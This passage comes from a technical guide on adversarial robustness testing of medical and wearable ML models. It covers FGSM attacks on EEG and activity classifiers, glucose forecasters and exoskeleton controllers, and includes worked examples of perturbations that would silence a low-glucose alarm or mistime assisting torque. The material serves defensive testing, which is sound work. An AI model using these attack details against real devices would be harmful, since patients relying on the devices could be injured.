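| P300, ShallowCNN | 66.59% | 66.60% | 33.46% | 33.41% |
| Error feedback, EEGNet | 62.50% | 62.72% | 39.04% | 37.50% |
| Error feedback, DeepCNN | 67.19% | 67.92% | 32.81% | 32.81% |
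| Error feedback, ShallowCNN | 67.54% | 67.83% | 32.46% | 32.46% |

The attack scores almost match the last column, two of them exactly. The attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer, right or wrong. The remaining accuracy of 31% to 39% probably comes mostly from windows that the networks had got wrong and the attack corrected, so it isn't a sign of robustness. If the attack had used the true label, the same ε would probably have brought accuracy close to zero.

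The true label is the better choice for a near-worst-case test on labelled data. The predicted label suits a simulation of an attacker who doesn't know the true label, but the tester should then count how many correct predictions became wrong, instead of reporting only the remaining accuracy.

Using the true label to compute the perturbation can cause label leaking if the model trained on FGSM examples. The perturbation depends on the label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation itself. This might explain why some networks scored higher under attack in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, which tested four networks on spectrogram images with pixel values from 0 to 1. DeepConvNet went from 47.7% on clean data to 99.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.1, and the paper's own network went from 88.2% to 100%. A confusion matrix in the paper is for a "robust model", which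 suggests that some of the networks had trained on attacked examples.

An attack that improves a classifier has failed, whatever the cause. The paper's own network also kept 99.9% accuracy at ε = 0.5. That can't be its worst-case accuracy, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey, and no classifier could then tell the four classes apart. The paper acknowledges that the scores may look unusually strong and attributes them to the spectrograms, the uniform training setup and the averaging of several models, but none of these would help with a plain grey image.

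### Aiming for a particular wrong answer

So far the attacker has wanted any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack picks a class t and lowers the loss for that class:

x' = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent. For a seizure detector, it is enough to run the untargeted attack and report results separately for windows with and without seizures, because errors on seizure windows can become missed seizures and errors on seizure-free windows can become false alarms. A targeted attack is useful when there are several classes and one confusion is especially dangerous, such as labelling a fall as sitting.

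FGSM is a poor tool for targeted attacks. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked a network trained on phone recordings, using data that ranged from −1 to 1. Targeted FGSM succeeded on 8.6% of windows at ε = 0.1 and on only 0.6% at ε = 0.9, while an iterated version with small steps succeeded on 65% and almost 100%, respectively. The success rate of untargeted FGSM rose from 74% to 90% over the same range. One large step can easily disrupt the pattern of walking, but it is much less likely to produce a signal the network classifies as a specific other activity. A low success rate for targeted FGSM is therefore very weak evidence that other targeted attacks would fail.

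### The fall from 95.1% to 3.4%

Researchers first tested these attacks on wearables in activity recognition, and one result from that period is still cited. In *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a review of 127 papers, Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026) state that FGSM cuts the accuracy of activity recognition from 95.1% to 3.4%. They cite *Adar*, a 2019 conference paper by Sah and Ghasemzadeh.

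The numbers are in that paper's abstract, which attributes them to "simple evasion attacks" and doesn't mention FGSM. A blog post by Sah about *Adar* describes several attacks, including FGSM, an iterated version and a one-step targeted attack, but it doesn't link the 3.4% to any of them or give the perturbation size, ε. FGSM may well be responsible, but the result is hard to use without ε, because almost any classifier will fail if ε is large enough.

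The input matters even more, because the attack changed features calculated from the sensor signal rather than the signal itself. The data came from 30 people doing six activities, with an accelerometer and a gyroscope sampled 50 times a second. The network that fell to 3.4% took 561 features from each 2.56-second window as its input. Many of these features depend on each other. For example, the largest value in a window can rise while the average falls, but only within limits. An attack that changes all 561 features independently can easily produce a combination that no movement or sensor fault could cause.

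Sah and Ghasemzadeh also attacked a convolutional network that read the raw signal, which is much closer to a modern wearable. Its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 16.8%, about the same as guessing among the six activities. The 16.8% may not be an FGSM result either, since the blog post describes the iterated attack as more damaging to this network. They also trained the feature-based network on attacked examples, which improved its robustness by 49.1% in the worst case but lowered its accuracy on clean data by 13.2%.

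Kurniawan and colleagues also credit the 2019 paper with a study of how attacks transfer between models, people, body positions and datasets. Sah and Ghasemzadeh published that study separately, in 2020.

### Transfer between models, people and body positions

In the 2020 study, Sah and Ghasemzadeh used accelerometer data from three public datasets. One came from 30 people with a phone at the waist, one from 10 people with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, and one from seven people going about their daily lives with a phone and a watch.

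To test whether the attack transfers between models, they calculated 45 features per window, trained six kinds of classifier on them and computed the perturbations from a neural network's gradients. The table gives the percentage of FGSM examples that succeeded at ε = 0.5. Each cell shows the rate for any wrong answer, followed after the slash by the rate for the answer "sitting".

| Attacked model | Waist phone | Body-worn sensors | Daily life |
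|---|---|---|---|
| The neural network itself | 95 / 37 | 87 / 83 | 78 / 6 |
| Logistic regression | 87 / 39 | 75 / 68 | 73 / 9 |
| Support vector machine | 86 / 29 | 76 / 39 | 71 / 0 |
| Random forest | 87 / 40 | 85 / 1 | 74 / 5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81 / 22 | 74 / 30 | 57 / 3 |
| Decision tree | 86 / 17 | 90 / 1 | 83 / 5 |

Untargeted attacks transferred well, but the perturbations were very large. The data ran from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.5 is a quarter of the range. On a raw accelerometer signal running from −2 g to 2 g, that would allow a change of up to 1 g in every sample.

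For the other three kinds of transfer, they used convolutional networks on the raw signal. To test transfer between people, they trained one network on half of the people and used it to attack a network trained on the other half. Untargeted attacks transferred well, though less well on the daily-life data. Targeted attacks mostly failed.

The results varied a lot between body positions. Perturbed windows from the chest sensor fooled the ankle network at most 40% of the time. Wrist windows fooled the chest network at rates that reached 90% or more, and up to 80% when the attack was targeted. Ankle windows fooled the wrist network up to 98% of the time, but almost never made it give the answer the attacker had chosen. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together. Three pairs are too few to establish that, and the highest untargeted success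 rate was from ankle to wrist, which are far apart.

Transfer between datasets was weak at small budgets. FGSM examples from the waist-phone network fooled the body-worn network 0.1% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 36% at ε = 0.9. Examples from the daily-life network fooled the waist-phone network 12% and 83% of the time at the same budgets. FGSM, which takes a single step, transferred better than the iterated attack. At ε = 0.5, it fooled the waist-phone network 51% of the time, compared with 33% for the iterated attack, although the iterated attack did slightly better on the network it was made for. Many small steps probably fit the perturbation to details of the source network that other networks don't share.

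These success rates are difficult to interpret. Sah and Ghasemzadeh define the success rate as the share of altered windows that the attacked model misclassifies, which should include windows it already misclassified without an attack. But in one test on the waist-phone data, a minimal-change attack scored 7.6% against a support vector machine that misclassified 23.6% of clean test windows. The score therefore probably leaves out some existing errors.

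This matters most for body position, because a network trained on one position is nearly useless at another. The chest network correctly classified only 24% of clean windows from the wrist. The 90% success rate either includes these existing errors, in which case most of the successes required no attack, or describes only the quarter of windows that the network classified correctly. A fair comparison would run the unaltered wrist windows, and the same windows with random-sign noise, through the chest network. Adding the perturbation made at the wrist to the chest sensor's own signal would be more realistic, since an attacker is unlikely to replace the whole recording.

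Even allowing for these problems, there are good reasons to expect targeted attacks to transfer worse than untargeted ones. With six activities, an untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any of the five wrong ones, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the chosen one. A targeted perturbation also has to imitate the chosen activity's pattern as the attacked network learned it. Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that targeted attacks succeeded more often when the attacked network classified the source network's clean data accurately. Two networks that rely on the same features are likely to mistake the same altered signal for sitting, for example.

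Zhang and Wu found a similar pattern in EEG. When they trained and tested on the same people, unsupervised FGSM using EEGNet's own gradients cut its accuracy on the P300 task from 82% to 19%. Perturbations made on DeepCNN cut it to 28%, but those made on ShallowCNN cut it only to 68%. EEGNet's perturbations had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds, and DeepCNN's were similar but a little more spread out. ShallowCNN's were spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies.

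They also simulated an attacker who buys the device, records its outputs for their own brain signals and trains a substitute network on those outputs. With data from one outsider, the attack cut EEGNet's accuracy from 76% to 40% when the substitute had the same design, and to about 52% when the design differed. Keeping the training data private, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend, would not have stopped this attack.

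Sah and Ghasemzadeh's other recommendation, to use nearest-neighbour classifiers or decision trees, is also doubtful, because an attack designed for their nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it 86% of the time. They kept the main conclusions about transfer in a 2024 journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, and released their code.

### Newer wearable models

Most of this evidence dates from 2019 and 2020 and concerns small networks trained on a single dataset. FGSM is still routinely used. *GENADA* (2026), which presents a new attack on time series, lists FGSM, its iterated version and PGD as standard baselines. In a typical setup, *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) used FGSM with a budget of 0.1 as one of six attacks on 128 datasets.

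Newer activity-recognition networks remain vulnerable. *WearGuard* (2025) adds a small network that tries to reconstruct the clean motion signal before classification, and trains the classifier to give consistent results over time. It recovered more than 85% of clean accuracy under four attacks. If clean accuracy were 95%, accuracy under attack would be at least 81%, so roughly one window in five could still be misclassified. The result would be stronger if the attacks had calculated their gradients through the reconstruction step.

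Standard electrocardiogram classifiers were similarly vulnerable in *SCAR* (2025), keeping only 4.1% robustness under PGD. Training on PGD examples raised robustness to 90.2% against an attack that visibly reshapes the heartbeat, but training on the reshaped heartbeats gave only 3% robustness against noise-like attacks. A defence that works against one kind of perturbation may therefore fail against another.

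Probably the most important change since 2020 is that many developers now adapt a foundation model to their task instead of training a network from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that someone else trained on recordings from many sources. The part developers reuse, called the encoder, turns a recording into a list of numbers that summarises it. The encoder's weights are often public, so an attacker can calculate gradients through a large part of a device's network without any access to the device.

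*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) turned this into an FGSM attack on EEG classifiers. The public encoder does not output class scores, so the attacker needs a small set of labelled recordings for the same task. The attacker runs these through the encoder and averages the outputs for each class to get a prototype. A new recording's score for each class is the cosine similarity between the encoder's output for it and that class's prototype. The attacker computes an ordinary classification loss from these scores and takes one FGSM step using the loss's gradient through the encoder.

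With few labelled recordings, differences between people or sessions can distort the prototypes. Cong and colleagues therefore rescale the summaries to give less weight to directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot. A small set also makes estimates of that variation unreliable, so the researchers pull each estimate towards the average.

They tested the attack on three EEG tasks and four public encoders. Some of the attacked classifiers only added a new final layer to the encoder, while others had retrained all of its weights. The perturbations transferred to both kinds, including in tests on new people, without the attacker ever querying the target. They consistently did more damage than attacks that push the encoder's output away from its original value without using class information. This makes sense because a change in the encoder's output is harmless if the final layer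 ignores it.

The attacker must know the true class of each recording and be able to alter the recording before it reaches the classifier. But keeping the finished model's weights secret offers much less protection when most of them were initialized from a public model. A manufacturer that builds on a public encoder should run FGSM through both the encoder alone and the finished model.

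## Attacking a regressor: glucose forecasts, joint moments and gait phase

Almost any perturbation changes a regressor's output a little, and there is no class boundary to show when an attack has succeeded. The tester therefore has to decide which direction of error is dangerous and how large an error a patient can tolerate. FGSM works well on regressors, but using the same procedure as for a classifier can give a misleading result or none.

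### Attacking the output in both directions

Developers usually train a regressor to minimise the squared error, L = (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the model's estimate for the window x and y is the true value. The gradient of this loss is

∇ₓL = 2(f(x) − y)∇ₓf(x)

The last part, ∇ₓf(x), is the rate at which the estimate rises with each input value. The factor f(x) − y is the model's error on the clean window, and it causes a problem whichever value the tester uses for y.

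Zhang and Wu attacked classifiers without the true label by using the model's own prediction instead. This works because the predicted probability is almost never exactly 1, so the loss still has a nonzero gradient. With a regressor, the same substitution makes f(x) − y zero, so every gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the window unchanged. The resulting robustness curve is flat, which a tester could mistake for perfect robustness.

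When the loss uses the true value, FGSM does change the window, but it only pushes the estimate further in the direction of its existing error. Suppose someone's glucose will be 64 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) in half an hour and the model forecasts 60. FGSM will lower the forecast, which increases the error, but a low-glucose alarm would sound anyway. The dangerous attack would raise the forecast above the alarm level, and this test doesn't cover it. Using the true value is the right way to look for the largest squared error, but the most harmful error can be in the opposite direction.

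The remedy is to leave out the loss and attack the estimate itself, once upward and once downward:

x_up = x + ε·sign(∇ₓf(x))

x_down = x − ε·sign(∇ₓf(x))

This requires no true value, and a single gradient calculation serves both directions. By the same straight-line approximation as for classifiers, the estimate moves by at most about

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where gᵢ is now the gradient of the estimate with respect to input value i. As before, each channel can have its own ε. The bound is not a certificate, since a curved model can move further than its slope suggests, so the tester still has to run the model on both altered windows. Many networks also output a standardised value, which the tester must multiply by the output's standard deviation to get back to mg/dL or newton-metres (Nm).

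Some regressors output several numbers, such as the next 12 glucose values or the moments at the hip and knee. FGSM differentiates a single number, which should be the one that triggers the harm. For an alarm that sounds when any forecast value falls below a cutoff, the tester should try to raise the lowest value. For an exoskeleton, it makes sense to attack each joint separately.

Limits on the output can also make the gradient zero. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes an attack on a network that sets insulin doses from the last 37 glucose readings and 37 insulin values. At most of its five-minute steps, the right dose is zero. If a network produces those zeros by cutting off negative values, its gradient is zero whenever it cuts off a value, and FGSM can't find the change that would trigger a dose. The tester should then attack the value before the cut-off.

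### A missed low-glucose alarm

A continuous glucose monitor usually takes a reading every five minutes, so 12 readings cover an hour. Suppose a forecaster uses these 12 readings and has a gradient of 0.117 for each, so the gradients sum to 1.4. Raising every reading by 10 mg/dL raises the forecast by 14 mg/dL. A forecast of 68 becomes 82, and a low-glucose alarm set at 70 does not sound. Independent noise with σ = 10 mg/dL on each reading changes the forecast with a standard deviation of only 10 × 0.117 × √12, or about 4 mg/dL.

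The noise would still silence this alarm about 31% of the time, because the clean forecast is only 2 mg/dL below the alarm level. If the clean forecast were 60 mg/dL, noise would silence the alarm less than 1% of the time, while the attack would still succeed by raising the forecast to 74. Missed alarms are therefore worth reporting separately for forecasts near the alarm level and forecasts well below it.

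Every gradient in this example is positive, so the FGSM perturbation is a constant offset, and a badly calibrated sensor could cause the same missed alarm without an attacker. A forecaster that follows trends might instead fit a straight line through the 12 readings and extend it by 30 minutes. Its gradients would then run from −0.36 for the oldest reading to 0.53 for the newest. They add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to about 3. FGSM lowers the first five readings and raises the last seven, which creates a false upward trend.

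| Change to the 12 readings | Forecaster with equal gradients | Straight-line forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM upward, ε = 10 mg/dL | +14 mg/dL | +30 mg/dL |
| Constant offset of +10 mg/dL | +14 mg/dL | +10 mg/dL |
| Independent noise, σ = 10 mg/dL | ±4 mg/dL | ±10 mg/dL |

The straight-line forecaster is about twice as sensitive to FGSM as the other forecaster, but less sensitive to a calibration error. A clinic that worries mainly about calibration would therefore rank the two wrongly if it tested them only with FGSM.

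### Early attacks on forecasters

Researchers first tried FGSM on regressors outside medicine. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked networks that forecast a household's power use and Google's share price. The networks were a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU, which process a series one step at a time. The table gives the increase in root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. FGSM and its iterated version could each change an input value by at most ε = 0.2, and the iterated version took 200 steps of 0.001.

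| Network | Power, FGSM | Power, iterated | Shares, FGSM | Shares, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

Some individual forecasts changed far more than these seemingly modest increases. The CNN's power forecast for one hour fell from 2.10 kW to 1.36 kW under FGSM and 0.37 kW under the iterated attack. Its forecast for another hour rose from 4.51 kW to 5.24 kW and 6.94 kW, respectively. The forecasts moved in opposite directions, as expected if the sign of the existing error determines which way the attack pushes.

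FGSM was clearly not the worst case for these networks. At larger budgets it raised the error little further, while the iterated attack kept raising it. On the share-price data, FGSM perturbations made for the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, compared with 12.9% for perturbations made from the LSTM's own gradients, even though an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it.

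Mode and Hoque's formula uses the same symbol for the model's prediction and the correct value, which could mislead anyone copying the method. If they had used the prediction, the attack would have done nothing, so the rise in error implies that they used the correct value. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) also uses the true target in its FGSM attacks on regressors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) applies FGSM and the iterated attack to LSTM forecasters, then tries to defend them with altered training data and perturbations during training.

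*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises such attacks because they were designed for images and don't account for features specific to forecasting. Overlapping windows are one example. Five minutes after one glucose forecast, the next window contains 11 of the same 12 readings. If the tester runs FGSM separately on each window, it may raise a reading in one and lower the same reading in the other. An attacker who changes readings as the sensor sends them can choose only one value for each reading.

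### Attacks on glucose management

A group at the University of British Columbia and Canada's National Research Council has attacked glucose-forecasting models in several studies. The 2024 and 2025 studies used a constrained search tool, not FGSM, so their results do not belong on an FGSM robustness curve.

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) studied an app that forecasts glucose and recommends insulin. The attacker intercepts the Bluetooth link from the glucose monitor and raises its readings, so that the app forecasts high glucose and recommends insulin the patient doesn't need. The commercial app's model is secret, so the researchers attacked a published substitute, a bidirectional LSTM. They used eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes.

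The search tool, URET, tries sequences of permitted changes and keeps the ones that best serve the attack. Elnawawy and colleagues let it change only the monitor's readings. To keep the altered readings physiologically possible, they restricted them to between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds they used for high glucose. They tested only attacks that raised the forecast.

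Without an attack, the RMSE averaged about 18.3 mg/dL across six personal models and one trained on everyone's data. It rose for every model under attack, and rose more with the after-meal limits, but the new errors appear only in a chart. The attack turned normal glucose into a forecast of high glucose in 67.4% to 100% of fasting cases, depending on the person, and in 44.2% to 97.9% of after-meal cases. When glucose was actually low, it produced a high forecast in 72.4% to 100% of fasting cases and 28.0% to 100% of after-meal cases.

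These rates are alarming, but they are weak evidence that the neural network is fragile. The limits required the tool to raise a reading of 65 mg/dL by at least 60 mg/dL for a fasting patient and by at least 115 mg/dL after a meal, which are much larger changes than FGSM normally makes. A forecaster that simply repeated the latest reading would fail every time the attacker altered that reading. The study does clearly demonstrate the danger of an app that trusts an insecure Bluetooth link, and replacing the neural network would not fix that.

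Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the attack to 12 people and again found some much easier to attack than others. Two of the three people in the less vulnerable group had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their ordinary data. Training one kind of anomaly detector only on this group raised the share of altered readings it caught by 27.5%. It is hard to know from only 12 people whether the grouping would hold for new patients.

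The same group used FGSM in a later study, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), taking one step with a budget of 20 mg/dL and a squared-error loss. They also ran PGD. The study mainly tested how well anomaly detectors catch altered readings. It kept the requirement that altered fasting readings lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL, which conflicts with the FGSM budget for any reading below 105, since adding 20 does not bring it to 125. Anyone testing the forecaster itself would have to decide which limit takes priority. They would also need to make the attack raise the forecast, as this attacker wants, because FGSM with a squared-error loss and the true value lowers any forecast that is already too low.

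### When the estimate drives a motor

An exoskeleton network typically estimates the joint moment or the gait phase. An error in the moment estimate directly changes the motor torque. Suppose the absolute gradients of the ankle network described earlier sum to 5 Nm per kilogram of body mass for each standardised unit. At ε = 0.1, FGSM could then shift the estimate by about 0.5 Nm/kg, or 40 Nm for someone who weighs 80 kg. The controller applies a fifth of the estimated moment, so the motor torque would be off by 8 Nm.

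The low-pass filter after the network may not stop an attack that pushes the estimate upward in every window, because the error hardly changes from one sample to the next and passes through almost intact. The filter would remove much of the effect of an attack that alternates between upward and downward pushes. The tester should therefore push the estimate in one direction for a whole stride and measure the filtered torque.

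Gait phase is the wearer's position in the stride, from 0% to 100%. A controller that uses it looks up the torque for the estimated phase, so a phase error makes the torque early or late. Suppose the torque rises from zero at 35% of the stride to 20 Nm at 50%, then falls back to zero at 62%, about when the foot leaves the ground. If the estimate is 5 points behind, which is a delay of only 60 milliseconds in a 1.2-second stride, the brace still applies about 8 Nm as the foot lifts off. The same error at 20% of the stride would not change the torque, because it is zero throughout that part of the stride.

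Gait phase also needs its own error measure, since 0% and 100% are the same instant. An estimate of 99% when the true phase is 1% is wrong by 2 points, not 98. Networks often avoid the jump by outputting the sine and cosine of the phase angle, which the controller converts back into a phase. If the tester attacks the squared error of the sine and cosine, some of the perturbation may go into scaling both outputs by the same factor, which doesn't change the angle. The tester can avoid this by attacking the phase error itself and taking the gradient through the conversion.

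Late torque can also work against the wearer. A device delivers power equal to its torque multiplied by the joint's angular velocity, so torque that helps while the joint moves one way resists once the joint reverses. You and Zhou (2026), in *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations*, examined this without an attack. They trained a network in simulation to turn recent hip and knee movement into assistance torque, ran it on recordings of nine people, and delayed its output by 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds.

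Modest delays increased the energy the device would have added to the movement, and in parts of the stride they brought its power closer to the biological pattern. A delay is therefore not always harmful, and its effect depends on when it occurs. The network's hip torque closely followed the shape of the biological moment, with a correlation of up to 0.94 on level ground, but the mismatch in power was larger, which a robustness test that scores only torque could miss.

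Very little has been published on adversarial attacks against exoskeleton or prosthesis controllers, so the closest evidence comes from legged robots. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022), a search for the most harmful changes to joint torques could make a simulated four-legged robot fall, but a two-legged one was robust. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a second network learned to push a four-legged robot until it fell. *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks* (2024) attacks networks that predict human poses, which is closer to biomechanics, but these networks don't control a motor.

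These robots are poor substitutes for a person in a brace. A robot depends entirely on its controller, whereas a wearer's own muscles supply most of the torque and can correct a small mistake. But a stroke survivor with a weak leg may have little ability to do so. We can't infer from the robot results how much mistimed torque such a person can tolerate, so that has to be tested in supervised trials.

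### Measuring harm instead of average error

An attack can make a device much more dangerous while barely changing its average error. Suppose a glucose forecaster has an RMSE of 18.3 mg/dL, and 4% of its forecasts are for periods of low glucose. An attack raises only those forecasts, by 14 mg/dL each. If the clean errors on them average zero, the RMSE rises only to 18.5 mg/dL, but the attack could prevent many of the most important alarms.

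*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) found the same problem without an attack. It compared forecasters on data from four clinical trials, with alarms set to aim for two false alarms a day. On average, the forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5% of the low-glucose episodes that began within half an hour of a bolus (a single larger dose of insulin), compared with 67.6% of all other episodes. An attack test should therefore report missed alarms after a bolus separately. It should also choose the alarm cutoff on clean data and keep it fixed, because adjusting it under attack would hide the attack's effect.

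A clinical error grid plots the forecast against the true glucose level and divides the plot into zones according to the clinical consequences of the error. In the Parkes grid, zones A and B are clinically acceptable and zones C to E are not. In the largest of the four trials, the trained forecaster with the highest RMSE, 27.9 mg/dL, had the smallest share of forecasts in zones C to E, at 1.06%. The one with the lowest RMSE, 24.1 mg/dL, had 1.31%. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that the less accurate forecaster was safer, but it does show that RMSE isn't a reliable guide to dangerous errors.

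The Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes can also hide missed alarms. A forecast of 82 when the true value is 68 falls in zone A, even though it keeps an alarm set at 70 from sounding. The grid's designers made it to judge glucose measurements, not alarms. A tester therefore needs both the share of forecasts in zones C to E and the number of missed alarms.

Another approach is to weight the errors by severity. In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues squared the change in the forecast and multiplied it by a weight. The weight was 64 if the attack turned a low forecast into a high one, 32 for normal to high and 16 for low to normal. Downward errors had weights of 8 or less. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledged that specialists should set the weights, but they had no specialists available.

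The weights favour the right direction for an attack that aims to cause an insulin overdose, but they can produce strange rankings. Moving a forecast from 68 to 82 scores 16 × 14², or 3,136, while moving one from 170 to 184 after a meal scores 32 × 14², or 6,272. A slightly high reading after a meal therefore counts as twice as bad as a missed low. The group's 2026 study replaced this score with one based on how far the attack moved the reading, and Elnawawy and colleagues state that it isn't clinically calibrated. Until clinicians agree on weights, it is probably better to count missed lows and false highs separately.

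A model can score well on average and still have learned the wrong effect of treatment. In simulations, Namazi and Shakeri changed the planned background insulin and compared the forecasts with the simulated outcome four hours later. Six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction of change more than 90% of the time. The likely reason is that insulin pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so the training data associate extra insulin with higher glucose. FGSM on the insulin inputs would exploit this mistake. A tester who has already calculated the gradients can check for it without further computation, since a positive gradient for insulin means the model predicts higher glucose when insulin increases.

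For an exoskeleton, the equivalent of an error grid is a set of torque limits across the stride. The tester can measure the largest torque error at each phase and how long the torque stays outside its limit. A cap on total torque isn't enough. You and Zhou limited their network's output to 50 Nm in either direction, but a switch from 50 Nm one way to 50 Nm the other would stay within that cap and produce an error of 100 Nm.

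Some systems limit the damage from a wrong estimate by checking it against a simpler model, and the tester should also measure the output after that check. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) is an insulin-delivery system in which a neural network can deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than a simple, conservative controller would. For someone who needs one unit an hour, a wrong forecast could add at most three units. Seven people used the system in daily life. The limit works even against a malicious network, but Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the glucose readings are genuine. The conservative controller uses the same readings, so a false reading could mislead it too. An attack test on such a system therefore has to feed the altered readings to both the network and the controller.

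## Sweeping Gaussian noise

A Gaussian noise sweep is easier to run than an FGSM attack, but the result varies from one random draw to the next. Loose straps and dry electrodes disturb the signal very differently from Gaussian noise, so a good result does not show that a device will tolerate them.

### Running the sweep

Once the tester has fixed the grid of σ or SNR values, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the trained model, put it in evaluation mode and save its output for every clean test window.
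2. Take one strength from the grid. If it is an SNR, convert it to a σ for each channel.
3. Draw independent Gaussian noise of strength σ for every sample in every channel, and add it to the signal.
4. Run the rest of the pipeline and save the new outputs, including probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise at least five times.
6. Calculate the errors for each person, average them over the draws, then average over people.
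7. Repeat for every strength and plot the averages, starting from zero noise. Show the spread between people and the spread between draws separately.
8. Plot a separate curve for each kind of error.

For step 2, *Prior-Guided Frequency-Calibrated Virtual EEG Channel Inference from Four Frontal Electrodes* (Xiao, 2026) gives a formula that works in any units: σ = RMS / √(10^(SNR/10)), where RMS is the signal's root-mean-square value in that channel and window.

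Two models being compared should receive the same noise, so that an unlucky draw affects both. *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis* (Yanık, 2026) did this by seeding the synthetic noise with each recording's identifier. It then resampled the patients 1,000 times and compared the methods on the same patients each time, which gives a margin of error for the difference between the methods.

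With five noise draws, the standard error of the mean is about 45% of the standard deviation between draws. More draws will shrink the standard error, but they can't reduce the uncertainty from testing only a few people.

Separate curves matter because noise rarely affects all errors equally. *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* describes a test with simulated muscle noise and motion in which the F1 score for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, fell from 0.857 to 0.795 at 0 dB. Classes with few training examples lost more than large ones, so a score dominated by normal rhythm would hide most of the loss.

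A noise sweep on a regressor should measure scatter and bias separately, because noise with a mean of zero can still shift a nonlinear model's estimates in one direction. Suppose a model estimates movement intensity from the mean square of a standardised accelerometer channel. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to that mean square on average, so the estimated intensity rises in almost every draw. Smoothing the output would remove much of the scatter but none of this bias.

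### Why random noise does less damage than FGSM

The logistic walking detector used earlier to explain FGSM has 384 weights, each either 0.02 or −0.02. Adding a noise value nᵢ to input i changes the logit by wᵢnᵢ, which has a mean of zero and a variance of wᵢ²σ². Because the noise values are independent, their variances add up. The total change in the logit therefore has a standard deviation of

σ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = σ‖w‖₂

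The fall under FGSM, as before, is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁.

For this detector, ‖w‖₂ is 0.02 × √384, or about 0.39, and ‖w‖₁ is 7.68. Noise with σ = 0.3 therefore typically moves the logit by 0.12, while FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves it by 2.30. The table also gives the share of noise draws that would flip the decision for a window with a clean logit of 2.0 and for one much closer to the boundary.

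| σ or ε | Noise, one standard deviation | FGSM | Draws that flip a logit of 2.0 | Draws that flip a logit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 2.30 | almost none | almost none |
| 1 | 0.39 | 7.68 | almost none | 10% |
| 2.6 | 1.02 | 20.0 | 2.5% | 31% |
| 5.1 | 2.00 | 39.2 | 16% | 40% |

FGSM flips the first window at ε = 0.26. Noise has to be ten times as large to flip it in one draw out of 40, and at that size the noise has almost seven times the signal's power. Noise of any strength flips at most half the draws, because it is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it. At moderate strengths, nearly all the errors come from windows already close to the decision boundary.

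The ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ determines how much more damage FGSM does than Gaussian noise of equal size. If all n weights have the same magnitude, the ratio is √n, as given earlier, or 19.6 for 384 inputs. If the model uses only k of its inputs, all equally, the ratio is √k. A longer window therefore widens the gap only if the model uses the extra samples.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains an early calculation of how much more random noise than adversarial noise a classifier can tolerate. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change to cause errors even 1% of the time. As the number of inputs grew, the classifier tolerated more random noise, but the smallest adversarial change stayed the same size.

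Neural networks aren't linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar rule for classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the input. To change the classification, a random perturbation has to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one (length is the square root of the summed squared changes). The rule closely matched their measurements on image networks. If the boundary curves sharply, the guarantee no longer applies and noise may do more damage.

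Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker chooses the worst perturbation from combinations of m random directions. The factor then falls to √(n/m). With 912 inputs and nine directions, it is about 10 instead of 30. A disturbance that can vary in only a few ways can therefore be far more harmful than white noise if it happens to take its worst form.

### Safety monitors for artificial pancreas systems

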